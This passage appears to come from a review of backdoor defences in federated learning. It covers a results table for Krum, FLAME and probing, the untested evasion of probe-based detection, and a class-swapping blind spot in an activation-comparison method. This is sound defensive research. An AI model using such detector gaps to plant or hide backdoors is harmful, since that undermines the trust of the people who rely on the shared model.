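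| Method | Text, scale-free | Text, regular | Images, scale-free | Images, regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 59% (71%) | 75% (70%) | 60% (79%) | 73% (79%) |
| Krum | 40% (71%) | 36% (71%) | 67% (76%) | 77% (75%) |
| FLAME | 12% (62%) | 7% (62%) | 10% (74%) | 14% (73%) |
| Probing, random defenders | 29% (69%) | 27% (70%) | 13% (84%) | 11% (86%) |
| Probing, well-placed defenders | 10% (71%) | 19% (69%) | 4% (85%) | 5% (86%) |

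Probing reduced the backdoor's success rate with little or no loss of accuracy, although FLAME suppressed the attack better on text in the regular network. A good part of the benefit came from where the defenders were placed. The results don't show how much the KL score contributes, because Pan and Tang always used it with the other two scores. Their attackers tried to evade distance and direction checks but not the probes, so the claim that secret probes are very hard to evade remains untested.

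Miscalibration can also affect the KL score. In a two-class model with a probability of 0.70 for the leading class, tripling the logits roughly triples the KL shift caused by a small amount of noise. At a probability of 0.99, the same change makes the shift about a thousand times smaller. An honest but overconfident model can therefore look unusually unstable or unusually stable, and the robust z-score penalises both.

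Pan and Tang expect detection to fail beyond some level of difference between participants' data, where honest diversity looks the same as manipulation. Their method also requires access to the model because it adds noise to internal features, so a server that receives only predictions can't use it. Such a server could send slightly altered copies of public inputs and check whether the answers agree, but an attacker whose answers closely follow the honest predictions would probably look as consistent as the honest participants.

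### Comparing internal activity

Pérez-Corral and colleagues compare how models organise inputs internally. For each pair of their 128 shared inputs, they calculate the share of a layer's units that are in the same state, active or inactive, for both inputs. This gives a 128 × 128 table of similarities for each layer. They then add up the differences between a participant's tables and the shared model's, giving less weight to later layers when the tables for earlier layers differ. If the first layer's entries differ by only 0.05 each, the second layer's weight falls to about 0.002.

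This comparison would solve the problem of participant A if A's model differed from the shared one only in the scale of its logits. Multiplying the logits by a positive number doesn't change which units are active, so A's divergence would be zero. But for the same reason, the comparison misses a participant that swaps its model's outputs for two classes. The swap makes the model give wrong answers for both classes but leaves the similarity tables unchanged.

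The experiments tested unusual data, not attacks. In the detection test, the participant with corrupted images was clearly distinguishable on both Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and CIFAR-10, but the other nine participants' data differed only moderately, with a concentration of 1. In a separate Fashion-MNIST test without corrupted data, lowering the concentration to 0.1 raised the divergences, and some honest participants remained different from the rest round after round. Pérez-Corral and colleagues did not repeat the detection test at this concentration, where false alarms are most likely, and they leave adversarial settings to future work.
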